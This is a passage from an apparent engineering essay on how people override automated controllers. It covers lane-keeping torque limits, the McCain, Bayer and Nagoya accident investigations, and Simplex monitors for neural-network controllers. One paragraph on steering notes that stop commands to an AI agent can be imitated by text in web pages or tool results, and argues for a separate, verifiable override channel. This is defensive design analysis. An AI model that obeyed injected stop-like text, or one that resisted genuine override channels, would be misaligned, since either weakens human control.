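The 9.5 Nm figure is higher than some researchers consider comfortable. Park and colleagues, citing Daun (2009) and van den Elzen and colleagues (2011), report that drivers felt overwhelmed and had difficulty overriding a lane-keeping system when its torque exceeded 3 Nm. At a radius of 0.19 metres, 3 Nm corresponds to a force of about 16 newtons, less than a third of the legal limit.

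The legal limit applies to the driver's total effort, whereas the 3 Nm figure covers only the system's torque. If the tyres add 1 Nm, as in the earlier example, overriding a 3 Nm system takes 4 Nm, or 21 newtons. That is still less than half the limit, so a car could pass the test and still be hard to override by the standard of those studies.

Industry evidence supports the higher figure. OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, reports a bench test with the suppliers' association CLEPA. All participants agreed that 50 newtons "can be easily handled" and considered it appropriate for every category of steering assistance. But someone at a test bench expects the force and has nothing else to do, and manufacturers have an interest in a generous limit. The test is reasonable evidence that people are strong enough to override 50 newtons, though much weaker evidence that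 a surprised driver would do so smoothly, without overshooting when the force disappears.

### A driver in charge, or a system in charge

Regulation 79 defines driver-assistance steering as a system in which the driver remains "at all times in primary control". The driver must be able to override the system at any time by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unexpected object in the road. The regulation excludes systems that follow signals from outside the vehicle, where the driver is not necessarily in primary control.

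Regulation 171 applies the same principle to more capable systems, including some that can propose a lane change and make it once the driver confirms. The driver alone is in charge of the vehicle and always remains responsible for it. The regulation defines an override as a temporary intervention through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering, and requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate the system safely at any time. Manufacturers must also keep the system's actions controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time. UNECE lists limiting the steering output as one way to do this.

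The regulation also covers handoffs the driver did not start. If the car begins to drift over a lane marking because the system has reached its limits, the system must warn the driver and avoid a sudden loss of steering support. After a failure, it must reduce its assistance gradually where that is safe. These provisions protect a driver who has hands on the wheel but was relying on the motor for part of the torque.

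Both regulations are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs lists a later, fourth series of amendments to Regulation 79, and the United Nations (2025) has notified countries of amendments to Regulation 171. A May 2026 proposal would change the paragraph on steering support at the system's limits.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers a different arrangement, automated lane keeping, in which the system drives and the driver may attend to something else until the system requests a takeover. In the version adopted in 2020, a steering input overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold designed to prevent unintentional overrides. The threshold must include both a force and a duration, and it varies with signs of the driver's attention. The system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input creates an imminent risk of collision.

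This exception lets the system override the driver, much as the reactor's process interlock can override the operator. It makes sense if a driver looks up from a film and grabs the wheel without checking the next lane. But it depends on the system detecting the danger correctly. If the system mistakes a shadow in the next lane for a car, it may resist a driver who is steering away from a real obstacle ahead.

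Under Regulations 79 and 171, the driver is supposed to be watching the road, so the system can yield to a fairly light pull on the wheel. If it yields by mistake, the driver is there to steer. Under Regulation 157, a driver who is reading could take control by accidentally knocking the wheel with a knee, which justifies a more demanding threshold.

### How much torque drivers accept

Park and colleagues tested how the strength and timing of assistance affect drivers. Eighteen people aged 23 to 29, all with at least a year's driving experience, drove a simulated car at about 70 km/h on a straight motorway. The system predicted how far the car would be from the lane centre one second later and applied torque in proportion to that distance.

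The researchers varied two settings. The torque at a reference distance of 2.45 metres, which represents a car leaving the lane at a typical angle, was 1, 2 or 3 Nm. The distance at which the system began to intervene was 0, 0.4 or 0.8 metres. With the middle settings, a predicted distance of 1.2 metres gives

2 × (1.2 − 0.4)/(2.45 − 0.4) = 0.78 Nm.

Each participant drove with each of the nine combinations twice. On the first drive, participants moved the wheel freely to feel the torque. On the second, they read messages on a phone and typed them in while driving.

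| Assist torque setting | Feeling of disturbance (0–100) | Satisfaction (0–100) | Variation in lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nm | 18.0 | 27.4 | 0.44 m |
| 2 Nm | 33.0 | 57.1 | 0.36 m |
| 3 Nm | 50.8 | 50.8 | 0.26 m |

More torque kept the distracted drivers closer to a steady line but disturbed them more. Satisfaction was highest at 2 Nm, although the difference from 3 Nm was not statistically significant. The weakest setting scored badly despite being the least intrusive, apparently because drivers noticed that it didn't keep the car in its lane.

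Drivers also disliked late intervention. Satisfaction was 47.5 when the system intervened from the centre of the lane, 50.6 when it waited until the car was 0.4 metres off centre, and 37.3 at 0.8 metres. At 0.8 metres, many drivers noticed the departure or the correcting torque late and then moved the wheel abruptly. A curve fitted to the results puts the greatest satisfaction at an interpolated setting of about 2.3 Nm and 0.27 metres, which nobody drove with.

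These results concern comfort and lane keeping more than overriding. Park and colleagues capped the torque at 3 Nm because of the earlier findings, so they did not test whether drivers struggle above it. Each drive lasted just over a minute, and the simulator did not reproduce the feeling of the car rotating. Their system also did not reduce its torque when the driver resisted, a feature they proposed to study next.

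Park and colleagues cite research by Reagan and colleagues (2017) in which drivers' opinions of lane keeping varied across five production vehicles. This is consistent with the idea that settings matter, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of torque because the vehicles also differ in other ways. Whether drivers find the torque acceptable matters for safety, since a driver who dislikes it may turn the system off.

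### Working out which lane the driver wants

Nishimura and colleagues studied a system that blends the driver's steering torque with its own. It multiplies each torque by the car's sideways speed and averages the result over a short period to get a quantity they call pseudo-work. Pseudo-work is positive if the torque acts in the direction the car is moving sideways and negative if it acts against that motion.

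Suppose the car moves right at 0.5 metres a second while the driver pulls right with 1.5 Nm and the motor pulls left with 1 Nm. Multiplying each torque by the car's sideways speed gives 0.75 for the driver and −0.5 for the motor, so the driver is leading and the system is resisting. The system then lowers its gain, which weakens the motor's resistance. When the gain has dropped to 30% of normal, the system treats this as a lane change and moves its target by one lane width. The gain rises again towards the end of the manoeuvre, by which time the motor is helping to bring the car into the new lane.

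The researchers compared this blending system with driving unassisted and with a system that switches its target when the car is less than 1.5 seconds from crossing the line. Five men aged 22 or 23 took part in each of two scenarios, driving at 60 km/h on a straight simulated road. When they overtook groups of three cars, their average peak torque was 1.80 Nm without assistance, 2.30 Nm with the blending system and 2.21 Nm with the line-crossing system. The average error in lane position on straight stretches fell from 0.34 metres without assistance to 0.19 metres with either system.

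The blending system therefore seems to have raised drivers' peak steering torque by about half a newton-metre, but with so few participants and large differences between them, the increase may be due to chance. Its advantage was that the motor's torque changed smoothly. The line-crossing system reversed its torque sharply when it switched targets, which would be awkward for a driver who had just decided to stay in the lane.

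The official override test exposes a weakness in pseudo-work. In that test, the driver holds the car straight while the system tries to change lanes, so the sideways speed is close to zero. Both pseudo-work values are therefore also close to zero, however hard the driver and the motor pull against each other. To allow for sensor noise, Nishimura and colleagues treat the driver and the system as cooperating unless the driver's value falls below −0.2 or the motor's below −0.1. This rule counts a stalemate as cooperation, so the motor keeps its full gain.

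### Strong and weak guidance

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System*, identify this weakness in pseudo-work methods and propose a remedy. Their system checks whether the driver and the motor are pulling in opposite directions. It replaces sideways speed with a measure of how far the driver's and motor's intended paths diverge, so it can detect a conflict even when the car hardly moves sideways.

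Their system also uses a neural network to predict lane changes. The network takes the last three seconds of data on the driver's head movements, the steering angle and the car's motion, and predicts whether the car will cross a lane boundary within the next three seconds. If it predicts a crossing, the system plans a path into the next lane and helps the driver follow it. The network classified 94.8% of the test samples correctly. These samples came from three participants' later driving. The figure doesn't show how often the system would start an unwanted lane change per hour of driving, because neighbouring samples are similar and one mistake can span many of them.

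Twelve drivers aged 20 to 35 tested the system in a simulator at about 70 km/h. Strong guidance could steer the car without the driver's help, while weak guidance had at most 40% of the strong guidance's torque and needed the driver to contribute. Each driver tried both strengths with planned lane changes of 4, 6 and 8 seconds, and also drove without assistance. The researchers limited the maximum torque so that drivers could always overrule the guidance.

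Both weak and strong guidance reduced variation in lane position, with no significant difference between them. Every combination except weak guidance with the 8-second path shortened lane changes. Only strong guidance with the 4-second path made drivers work significantly harder than in manual driving. Conflicts were also more common with the 4-second paths, probably because the system turned faster than drivers wanted. Yan and colleagues preferred strong guidance with a 6-second path and suggest that drivers tolerate high torque if it acts in the direction they want. The earlier research the paper cites had found strong guidance intrusive.

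One recorded case shows what happened when the system was wrong. It predicted a lane change that the driver did not intend and began to steer towards the next lane. The driver resisted, the system detected the conflict and faded out its torque, and it then planned a new path in the original lane. The fade follows the formula

K = (K₀/2)(1 − tanh[4(t − 1)]),

where K₀ is the gain at the moment of detection and t the time since then in seconds. After half a second, the motor still has 98% of its gain. It has half after one second and 2% after a second and a half. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before the gain has halved.

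A gradual fade prevents a jolt when the driver is pulling against the motor, but it would be slow if the driver had to swerve around a pedestrian. In those first moments, the driver depends on the torque limit rather than on conflict detection. Yan and colleagues did not test emergencies, but they cite earlier simulator research in which steering against strong guidance slightly increased the risk of collision compared with weak guidance or manual driving, even though drivers holding the wheel reacted about as quickly as usual.

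They also report that the system adjusted its torque correctly every time it detected a conflict. This result excludes any conflicts it failed to detect, which are more worrying.

### Missed and false overrides

A missed override occurs when the driver means to take control and the system yields too late or not at all. A false override occurs when the system yields to steering torque the driver did not intend, such as that caused by a pothole or the weight of an arm. Raising the torque threshold or lengthening the filter reduces false overrides but causes more missed ones.

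The torques that Nishimura and colleagues measured suggest that the margin for setting an override threshold is narrow. With the blending system, the average peak in the longer overtaking scenario was 2.30 Nm. A threshold of 3 Nm would miss a lane change of average force, while one of 1 Nm would be barely above the 0.95 Nm from a resting hand. A threshold at the legal limit of 9.5 Nm would miss practically every normal lane change.

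The consequences of a detection error depend on how the system responds to an override as well as on the threshold. In a system with a low torque cap, a driver whose override goes undetected can still steer but has to push harder. A false override briefly reduces assistance in a blending system, but in a system that switches off, it leaves nobody keeping the car in its lane if the driver relies on the motor and misses the warning. None of the three simulator studies tested a system that switches off when the driver steers, so they don't measure how often drivers fail to notice that it has.

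Other signals can ease the trade-off. The direction indicator, for example, lets the system detect a planned lane change before the driver applies any torque. The threshold can also depend on whether the driver is watching the road, as Regulation 157 provides. But each extra condition can add a new way to fail. A driver who swerves in an emergency rarely indicates first, so the system must never require the indicator before it yields.

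### What the pattern needs

Torque override depends on a shared physical channel, where a stronger pull has a definite effect even if the software misclassifies it. The driver also feels the motor's torque and can tell that the system is steering toward a different path.

Regulation 79 now allows steering systems with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In such a car, the driver's torque is only an input to a program, like the switch position on Schneider Electric's starter, and another motor produces the resistance the driver feels. For electronic steering functions, the United Nations rules require manufacturers to state which signals take priority on shared data lines wherever this could affect safety. Approval tests of complex systems must include cases where the driver or a higher-level system overrides a function.

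The machine's force also needs a limit that a person can exceed. Without one, resistance can make the machine push harder, as happened before the 1994 air crash at Nagoya, when an autopilot adjusted the tail to oppose the pilot's push on the controls. In a car, a controller with an integral term could wind up, accumulating error and making the motor pull harder for as long as the driver held the car away from the centre of the lane. A torque cap stops the increase, and tracking prevents the stored error from pulling the car sideways when the driver lets go.

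Finally, the system has to be able to distinguish an override from ordinary data. This is difficult on a steering column because the hands, the road and the motor all contribute to one reading, but the designer knows the range of each and can choose a threshold and filter accordingly. Messages to an AI agent have no comparable scale. Repeating an instruction to stop or typing it in capitals does not guarantee a stronger effect the way 4 Nm outweighs 3 Nm. A developer's instruction to stop is also text, as is a web page or test result that contains the word "stop". An override for an agent therefore needs a separate channel that ordinary data cannot enter, or a mark of origin that software outside the model can check.

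## Accident investigations and field records: how overrides and handoffs fail

Accident investigators can show how an override fails when a tired crew needs it at five in the morning, which simulator drives can't. Three of their reports cover a transfer between control stations on a warship, an interlock at a chemical plant and a force override in an airliner.

### The USS John S. McCain: a handoff nobody intended

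At 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and the two ships collided. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer's steering worked throughout, but control of it had moved to another station on the bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* that the crew perceived a loss of steering.

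The bridge had two adjacent control stations, the helm and the lee helm. According to Professional Mariner, a trade magazine that draws on the NTSB's full report, the crew was using both because the captain wanted one sailor to steer and another to handle the throttles, so that neither would be overwhelmed in the busy strait. At about 5:20 the crew moved control of the port throttle to the lee helm. At 5:20:39, before they had done the same for the starboard throttle, steering went to the lee helm too. The helmsman's commands no longer reached the rudders, which moved from 3 degrees starboard to zero, and the ship began to turn to port.

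After an order to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller. The throttles for the two propellers can be linked so that they move together, but they were not linked then. With the port shaft at 44 revolutions a minute and the starboard shaft at 87, the ship turned to port faster.

A station near the stern then took over the steering. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision*, that station already had an indicated rudder position of 33 degrees left. The sailor who took control there didn't know this, and the rudder swung hard left. The tank pump jumps in the same way when an operator switches to manual while the knob is still at an old setting. If the stern station had tracked the actual rudder angle while it was out of use, it could have taken over without moving the rudder. Starting at 5:23, steering passed back and forth between the bridge and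 the stern for 26 seconds. The bridge crew turned the rudders to starboard less than a minute before the collision, too late to prevent it.

The crew was steering in backup manual mode, which the NTSB says in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* "removed a safeguard against inadvertent transfer". According to the board's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, the transfer was probably unilateral, made from the lee helm with no action at the helm.

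Letting the receiving station make the transfer, as British guidance for high-speed craft recommends, only works if the person who takes control means to take it. A stricter rule would need an action from each side:

steering moves = helm releases it AND lee helm accepts it.

Under this rule, a slip at one station has no effect. But a station with a dead screen, or with nobody at it, could never release control, so a ship with this rule also needs a way for one side to take control in an emergency.

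The McCain had an emergency control of this kind, a large red button on the console that would have returned steering to the main helm. The crew could have used it without working out which station had control. The NTSB concluded that if they had pressed it when the steering seemed to fail, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision. Nobody pressed it, because they believed it sent steering to the stern.

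The Navy's investigation, in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), found that nobody on the bridge, including the commanding officer, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. The NTSB found that the written procedures didn't describe how to transfer control between stations. Fatigue added to the difficulty, as the lee helmsman had not slept the night before and the 14 people in the wheelhouse had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep.

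The NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures, as the probable cause. It listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor and found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely. In 2019 the Navy announced it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls. The board's ranking is debatable. Better training would probably have led this crew to press the button, but a transfer that required action at both stations would have protected even an untrained and exhausted crew.

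### Bayer CropScience: an interlock that people had learned to bypass

On the night of 28 August 2008, a tank exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reported on the accident in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The tank, known as the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in waste solvent so that the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and it decomposes faster when it is hotter. Operators were supposed to fill the tank about 30% full with clean solvent, heat it to 135°C, and only then feed in the waste, which normally contained up to about 22% methomyl. In the hot solvent the methomyl decomposed almost as fast as it arrived, so its concentration stayed below 0.5%. In a cold tank it would accumulate,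 and a large quantity could decompose at once when the tank warmed up.

Interlocks on the feed valve enforced this order:

feed may start = temperature high enough AND pressure low enough AND solvent circulating.

Before the explosion, operators had bypassed the temperature condition, and programmers installing a new control system had left the circulation condition in bypass. The operators also skipped filling the tank with solvent.

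The operators had a reason for bypassing the temperature interlock. More than one told the CSB that the heater could bring the solvent only to about 130°C, which was below the temperature the interlock required. At earlier start-ups, some operators had bypassed the interlock once the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target. They opened the valve by hand and let the reaction supply the remaining heat, which worked. In *Statements* (2009), CSB chairman Bresland and lead investigator Vorderbrueggen said that the company had known about the heater for years and that the workarounds "became the norm".

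But a bypass meant to cover a five-degree shortfall removes the condition at every temperature. This time the waste went into a nearly empty, unheated tank. When the operators started the circulation pump that evening, the contents were at 60 to 65°C, at least 70 degrees too cold. Faults upstream had also raised the methomyl concentration in the waste to as much as 40%, and the tank held no clean solvent to dilute it.

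The interlock only had to measure the temperature, so it would have blocked the feed even if nobody knew that the solvent was missing or the concentration was high. Bayer could have replaced the weak heater, or studied whether a lower limit, perhaps 125°C, was safe. Such a limit would have let the operators start with the weak heater and would still have stopped a feed at 65°C.

The instruments didn't make the danger obvious. A valve on the heater's steam supply was shut, so the heater wasn't working, and the heat came from methomyl and a related chemical that were already decomposing. But the temperature rose much as it did in a normal start-up, and the operator believed the heater was working. At about 10:25 p.m. a pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent and asked two colleagues to check it, and they were near the tank when it burst a few minutes later.

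The relief system couldn't prevent this, because a relief valve can release gas only as fast as its size allows. Bayer's relief system was suitable for a methomyl concentration of about 1%, and the CSB estimates that the tank contained at least 40%.

In 2005, a hazard-analysis team at Bayer considered a runaway reaction in this tank and found the protection adequate, assuming that the temperature interlock would be active and that operators would follow the procedure. In the layered calculation for the reactor, an interlock like this one would reduce the accident rate tenfold. But whenever operators bypassed it during start-ups, when the tank was most likely to be cold, it did not reduce the rate at all.

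Bypassing a safety interlock was supposed to require a password that operators didn't have, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass safety systems they considered troublesome. The operators also saw a high-level trip on the centrifuges, which separate methomyl crystals from the solvent, as a nuisance and used an open supervisor screen to bypass it. The trip kept activating because the methomyl had failed to crystallise, which left too much liquid in the centrifuges. The same fault was sending concentrated methomyl to the tank.

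Handoffs between people failed as well. The night shift began feeding the tank at about 4 a.m. but didn't tell the day shift. A day-shift operator thought the tank was still empty and didn't sample it. In the evening, the day shift failed to pass on a laboratory result showing far too much methomyl. The CSB concluded that proper communication at the shift changes would most likely have prevented the explosion.

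The CSB called the intentional overriding of the interlock a principal cause when it announced its report. The habit probably lasted because the crew's own experience made the bypass seem safe. If the bypass carried a 1% risk of an explosion at each start-up, a crew would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten start-ups without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

### Nagoya: an override that reached only one of two controls

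A driver can overpower the assist motor in a car because both turn the same steering column. In the China Airlines Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, the pilot could overpower the autopilot on one control surface while the autopilot kept moving another. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

Two surfaces at the tail raise or lower an airliner's nose. The pilot's control column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the rear of the tailplane. The tailplane can also tilt, and on the A300 it has about three times the elevator's area. Pilots call tilting it trimming, and it saves them from having to hold a steady force on the column. In this accident the autopilot's trimming worked rather like the integral term in a PI controller. The correction kept growing as long as the aircraft stayed below the path the autopilot was set to follow, and it remained in place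 afterwards.

According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996), the first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered a lever that selects go-around, the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its glide path. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around still selected. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the column to get back down, while the autopilot tilted the tailplane to raise the nose.

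The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* gives more detail. The two commands opposed each other for about 30 seconds, during which the tailplane moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of about 12.3 degrees. The crew disconnected the autopilot at about 700 feet, but the tailplane stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, its automatic stall protection increased thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings.

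The captain took the controls at about 510 feet without knowing the tailplane's position, and was surprised by how strongly they resisted. He gave up on landing and selected go-around, which added still more thrust. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed beside the runway.

The A300 did have a force override. In most modes, the autopilot disconnected if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column. This is about 147 newtons, or nearly three times the legal limit for overriding a car's lane-keeping. The full rule was

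disconnect = force above 15 kg AND mode is neither land nor go-around.

In land and go-around modes, a pilot's push still moved the elevator, but no amount of force stopped the autopilot from trimming. The FAA lists as an underlying assumption that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long. The operating manual did caution that in those modes "a risk of out of trim is real".

The crew had little chance of noticing the problem from the instruments. The trim wheels and indicators are outside the view of a pilot looking ahead, and the cockpit was dark. An alarm can sound when the tailplane moves, but the autopilot suppressed it while engaged. The first officer tried the trim switch on his column, but the autopilot had disabled that switch too. Turning the trim wheel by hand would have overridden the automatic trim.

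Airbus had already described a fix in a June 1993 service bulletin. The modification would disconnect the autopilot at the same force of 15 kilograms in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classified it as "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the flight control computers next needed repair.

After the crash, the French authorities ordered modification of the computers in August 1994. The FAA followed in November with a limit of 60 days, and Airbus reclassified its bulletin as mandatory in December. Every account says the modified autopilot disconnects when a pilot pushes with more than 15 kilograms of force. The FAA limits the disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet in one passage, as a Japanese notice to another airline does, but applies it to both land and go-around modes in another. Even the narrower version would have covered the half-minute in which the tailplane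 moved, because the aircraft was in go-around mode and above 800 feet. The autopilot would then have disconnected if the first officer was pushing hard enough, which he probably was, since the investigators describe the resistance he felt as strong.

A force disconnect also has to act early. In 1991, the crew of an Airbus A310 at Moscow pushed against the autopilot during a go-around until the tailplane reached its limit. The autopilot then changed mode, and the crew's continued pushing disconnected it. They now had control of an aircraft badly out of trim, but they believed the autopilot was still on. The nose rose to about 88 degrees and the aircraft stalled, then dived and climbed until the crew recovered it after the fourth cycle. If the autopilot had disconnected at the first firm push, the tailplane would have had little time to move, and the crew would have taken over an aircraft close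 to normal trim.

Crews had also recovered from similar conflicts in 1985 and 1989. Airbus sent operators a summary of these incidents, but the Japanese investigators found that it lacked the technical background needed to understand the hazard. The investigators listed twelve factors, which include the captain's delay in taking over and poor coordination between the pilots, as well as a lever that was easy to trigger by mistake, unclear manuals, the missing warning and the failure to make the modification mandatory. The list is more balanced than the FAA suggests when it describes the investigation as focused mainly on crew error.

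### How often people take over

Measuring how often people take over from a controller requires counting what happens in ordinary operation. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* reports such a count from around 2000. Honeywell, where they worked, had assessed 26,000 PID controllers across a range of process industries.

| Rating | Share of controllers |
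|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

A controller counted as "open loop" if, for more than 30% of the data, it was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit. The 36% therefore includes controllers with output stuck at a limit as well as those in manual. Elsewhere in the paper, Desborough and Miller say that operators had taken almost 30% of controllers out of automatic control.

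Both figures count good decisions together with bad ones. Some controllers belong in manual most of the time, such as one that regulates a bypass flow used only during start-up. But many of the controllers in manual were obsolete or had a problem that prevented operators from returning them to automatic, so people were often working around equipment that nobody had fixed, as at Bayer.

The survey is about 25 years old, and Honeywell had a commercial interest in showing that plants needed better monitoring, so the exact share may not apply to plants today. Even if the true figure were ten points lower, plants would still have used manual control routinely and often for long periods, not just in emergencies.

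The paper also reports that as many as 30% of predictive controllers were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by tightening their limits. A count of switch positions would miss this second kind of override. For example, if a controller may move a valve by 5 percentage points at a time and an operator reduces this to 0.1, the screen still shows automatic control, but the operator has practically frozen the valve.

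Staffing helps explain why such problems last. Desborough and Miller estimate that a typical control engineer is responsible for 200 to 400 controllers. In a typical case they describe, a night operator changes a controller's gain to suit maximum production. The day operator, who is trying to save energy, hasn't heard about the change. Alarms go off repeatedly, so the day operator switches the controller to manual and has to keep adjusting the valve for the rest of the shift. This case wouldn't lead to an accident investigation, but it involves the same failure to pass on information as the shift changes at Bayer.

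Similar counts would be useful for interlocks and lane-keeping. A log of bypasses at Bayer could have shown the same interlock out of service at repeated start-ups. That would have given the hazard-analysis team, which was apparently unaware of the heater problem, a reason to ask. Mechanics could record at each service whether a car's lane-keeping is on. These records would measure how many owners switch it off, but they would not show whether an owner disliked the torque, drove on poorly marked roads, or switched it off once and forgot about it. Accident investigators are better placed to find out why someone took over, because they can interview the people involved and compare their accounts with recorded data.

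### What the accidents have in common

The crews at Singapore and Nagoya were wrong about who or what had control. The McCain's helmsman thought the steering had failed when another station had control of it, and the A300's pilots didn't know the autopilot was moving the tailplane against their inputs. A clear display could have corrected either mistake.

At Bayer, by contrast, the control system showed the status of every safety interlock on a colour-coded display, and the operators had bypassed the temperature interlock themselves. Making the bypass more visible would have helped the hazard-analysis team more than the operators, who already knew about it and considered it normal.

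In all three accidents, people were working in a mode with less protection than another mode offered. Backup manual mode on the McCain allowed one-sided transfers, Bayer's operators opened the feed valve by hand with interlocks bypassed, and go-around mode on the A300 lacked the force disconnect. People using a backup mode, starting up a plant or abandoning a landing are also likely to be busy or dealing with something unusual. A designer who removes a protection from such a mode should have a specific reason, such as a sensor that may have failed, and should tell the people who will use the mode.

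People also lacked practice in handoffs, though the reports don't show that anyone had lost a manual skill through long reliance on automation. The McCain's crew didn't know how the override button worked. Bayer ran the methomyl unit for only a few months at a time, so start-ups were infrequent. Its managers assumed that experience with the new control system on a neighbouring unit would be enough.

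The Japanese investigators recommended more training in actions that pilots rarely perform in daily flight, such as mode changes and manual overrides. They also warned that training has limits because people think less clearly under stress, and called for a review of the autopilot's design that takes this into account. It is still reasonable to worry that people who are expected to take over may lose manual skill after months of watching, but measuring that loss would require testing the same people over time.

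All three machines followed fixed rules. The NTSB found no malfunction in the McCain's steering, and the A300's autopilot trimmed the tailplane as its manual described. Bayer's new control system contained a programming error that stopped the circulation shortly before the explosion, but the CSB concluded that the error didn't cause the accident.

Engineers could also read these rules, so Airbus was able to identify the problem and design a modification before the crash. The first officer at Nagoya had about 30 seconds. To benefit from the fixed rule, he needed to remember that his push would not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, realise that this mode was still active, and switch the autopilot off.

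## Theory and tests with learned controllers: what remains when the controller is not fixed or readable

Airbus corrected the A300's autopilot by changing a rule its engineers could read, but a neural network that drives a robot contains no such rule. The network's behaviour depends on hundreds or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the results were good.

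Learned controllers of this kind lie between the tank pump's PI controller and a language-model agent. They can be as hard to read as the agent, but they act on physical systems with a few measurable quantities and well-understood laws of motion. Engineers use them where ordinary control loops do badly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites a chemical reactor with changing behaviour, where a conventional PID controller missed its concentration target by large margins. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward, followed the target quickly and accurately.

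### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets a machine use a controller that nobody has verified. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). It has since spread to flight control and spacecraft (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026, *GURU*).

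The architecture has three parts. The high-performance controller, today often a neural network, normally commands the actuator. A simpler, verified controller is the fallback. A monitor watches the system and hands the actuator to the fallback before the system leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still bring it to safety. A reactor trip only forces a stop, but a fallback can keep controlling, which is necessary for a machine with no safe "off" position, such as a balancing robot.

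Suppose a neural network drives a cart along a corridor towards a wall, and the fallback does nothing but brake. At speed v and with deceleration a, the cart needs a distance of

d = v²/(2a)

to stop. At 3 metres a second (m/s) and a deceleration of 2 m/s², this is 2.25 metres. The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance in which the wall is farther away than d. A cart 2 metres from the wall is inside the set at 2 m/s, when it needs 1 metre to stop, and outside it at 3 m/s.

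The monitor has to switch before the cart reaches the edge of the set, because measuring, deciding and applying the brakes take time. If they take τ seconds, the monitor must switch when the distance to the wall falls to

vτ + v²/(2a).

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the cart needs 2.55 metres to stop from 3 m/s. But the network might speed up the cart during the delay. If the cart can accelerate at 1 m/s², it could reach 3.1 m/s by the time the brakes engage, and it would then need 2.71 metres in total. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the network could send during the delay.

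None of these calculations uses the network's weights, so the monitor's rule would stay the same even if developers retrained the network every night. Simplex therefore moves the need for inspection from the main controller to the monitor, the fallback and the model of the machine. For the cart, that model requires knowing its braking and acceleration, the delay and the accuracy of the distance sensor.

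An error in any of those can make the protection fail. If the floor is wet and the brakes can slow the cart at only 1.5 m/s², the monitor still switches at 2.55 metres. The cart covers 0.3 metres during the delay, which leaves 2.25 metres, but it needs 3 metres to stop. It hits the wall at 1.5 m/s, although the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two machines on this plan. In the first, a motor turned a horizontal arm to keep a pole hinged to its end upright. A small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, balanced the pole, and the fallback was a proportional controller.

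The pendulum's state consists of two angles and two speeds, so its recoverable set is a region in four dimensions. No formula gives the exact region, and the researchers instead fitted an ellipsoid inside it. For a state x, measured as the deviation from perfect balance, the monitor computes

index = xᵀPx,

where P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network gets control back only when it has dropped below 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the deviation, 0.1 is about a third of the way from balance to the edge.

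In the test, a hard push set the pole swinging, and the network drove it further towards instability. The monitor switched control to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

The network ran on Linux in one part of the computer, and software called a hypervisor separated it from a protected part that held the monitor, the fallback and the connections to the sensors and motor. The network's commands could reach the motor only through the protected part, which meets the condition that a hand-off-auto switch must sit on every path to the actuator. The monitor also switched to the fallback if a command from the network arrived late, which was a real possibility because the slowest round trip took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

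Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback can't recover. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they report that the problem never occurred. They also sampled states along the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation, with the pendulum's parameters varied by 5%, and found none from which the fallback failed. These results are good evidence that the design works for that pendulum, but they don't prove it.

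The second machine was a small rover that a network steered down a 20-metre course of corridors. The researchers could not write equations for every hazard, so the monitor measured distances with a laser and divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the innermost zone stopped the rover, and the network could not resume until an operator acknowledged the stop. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

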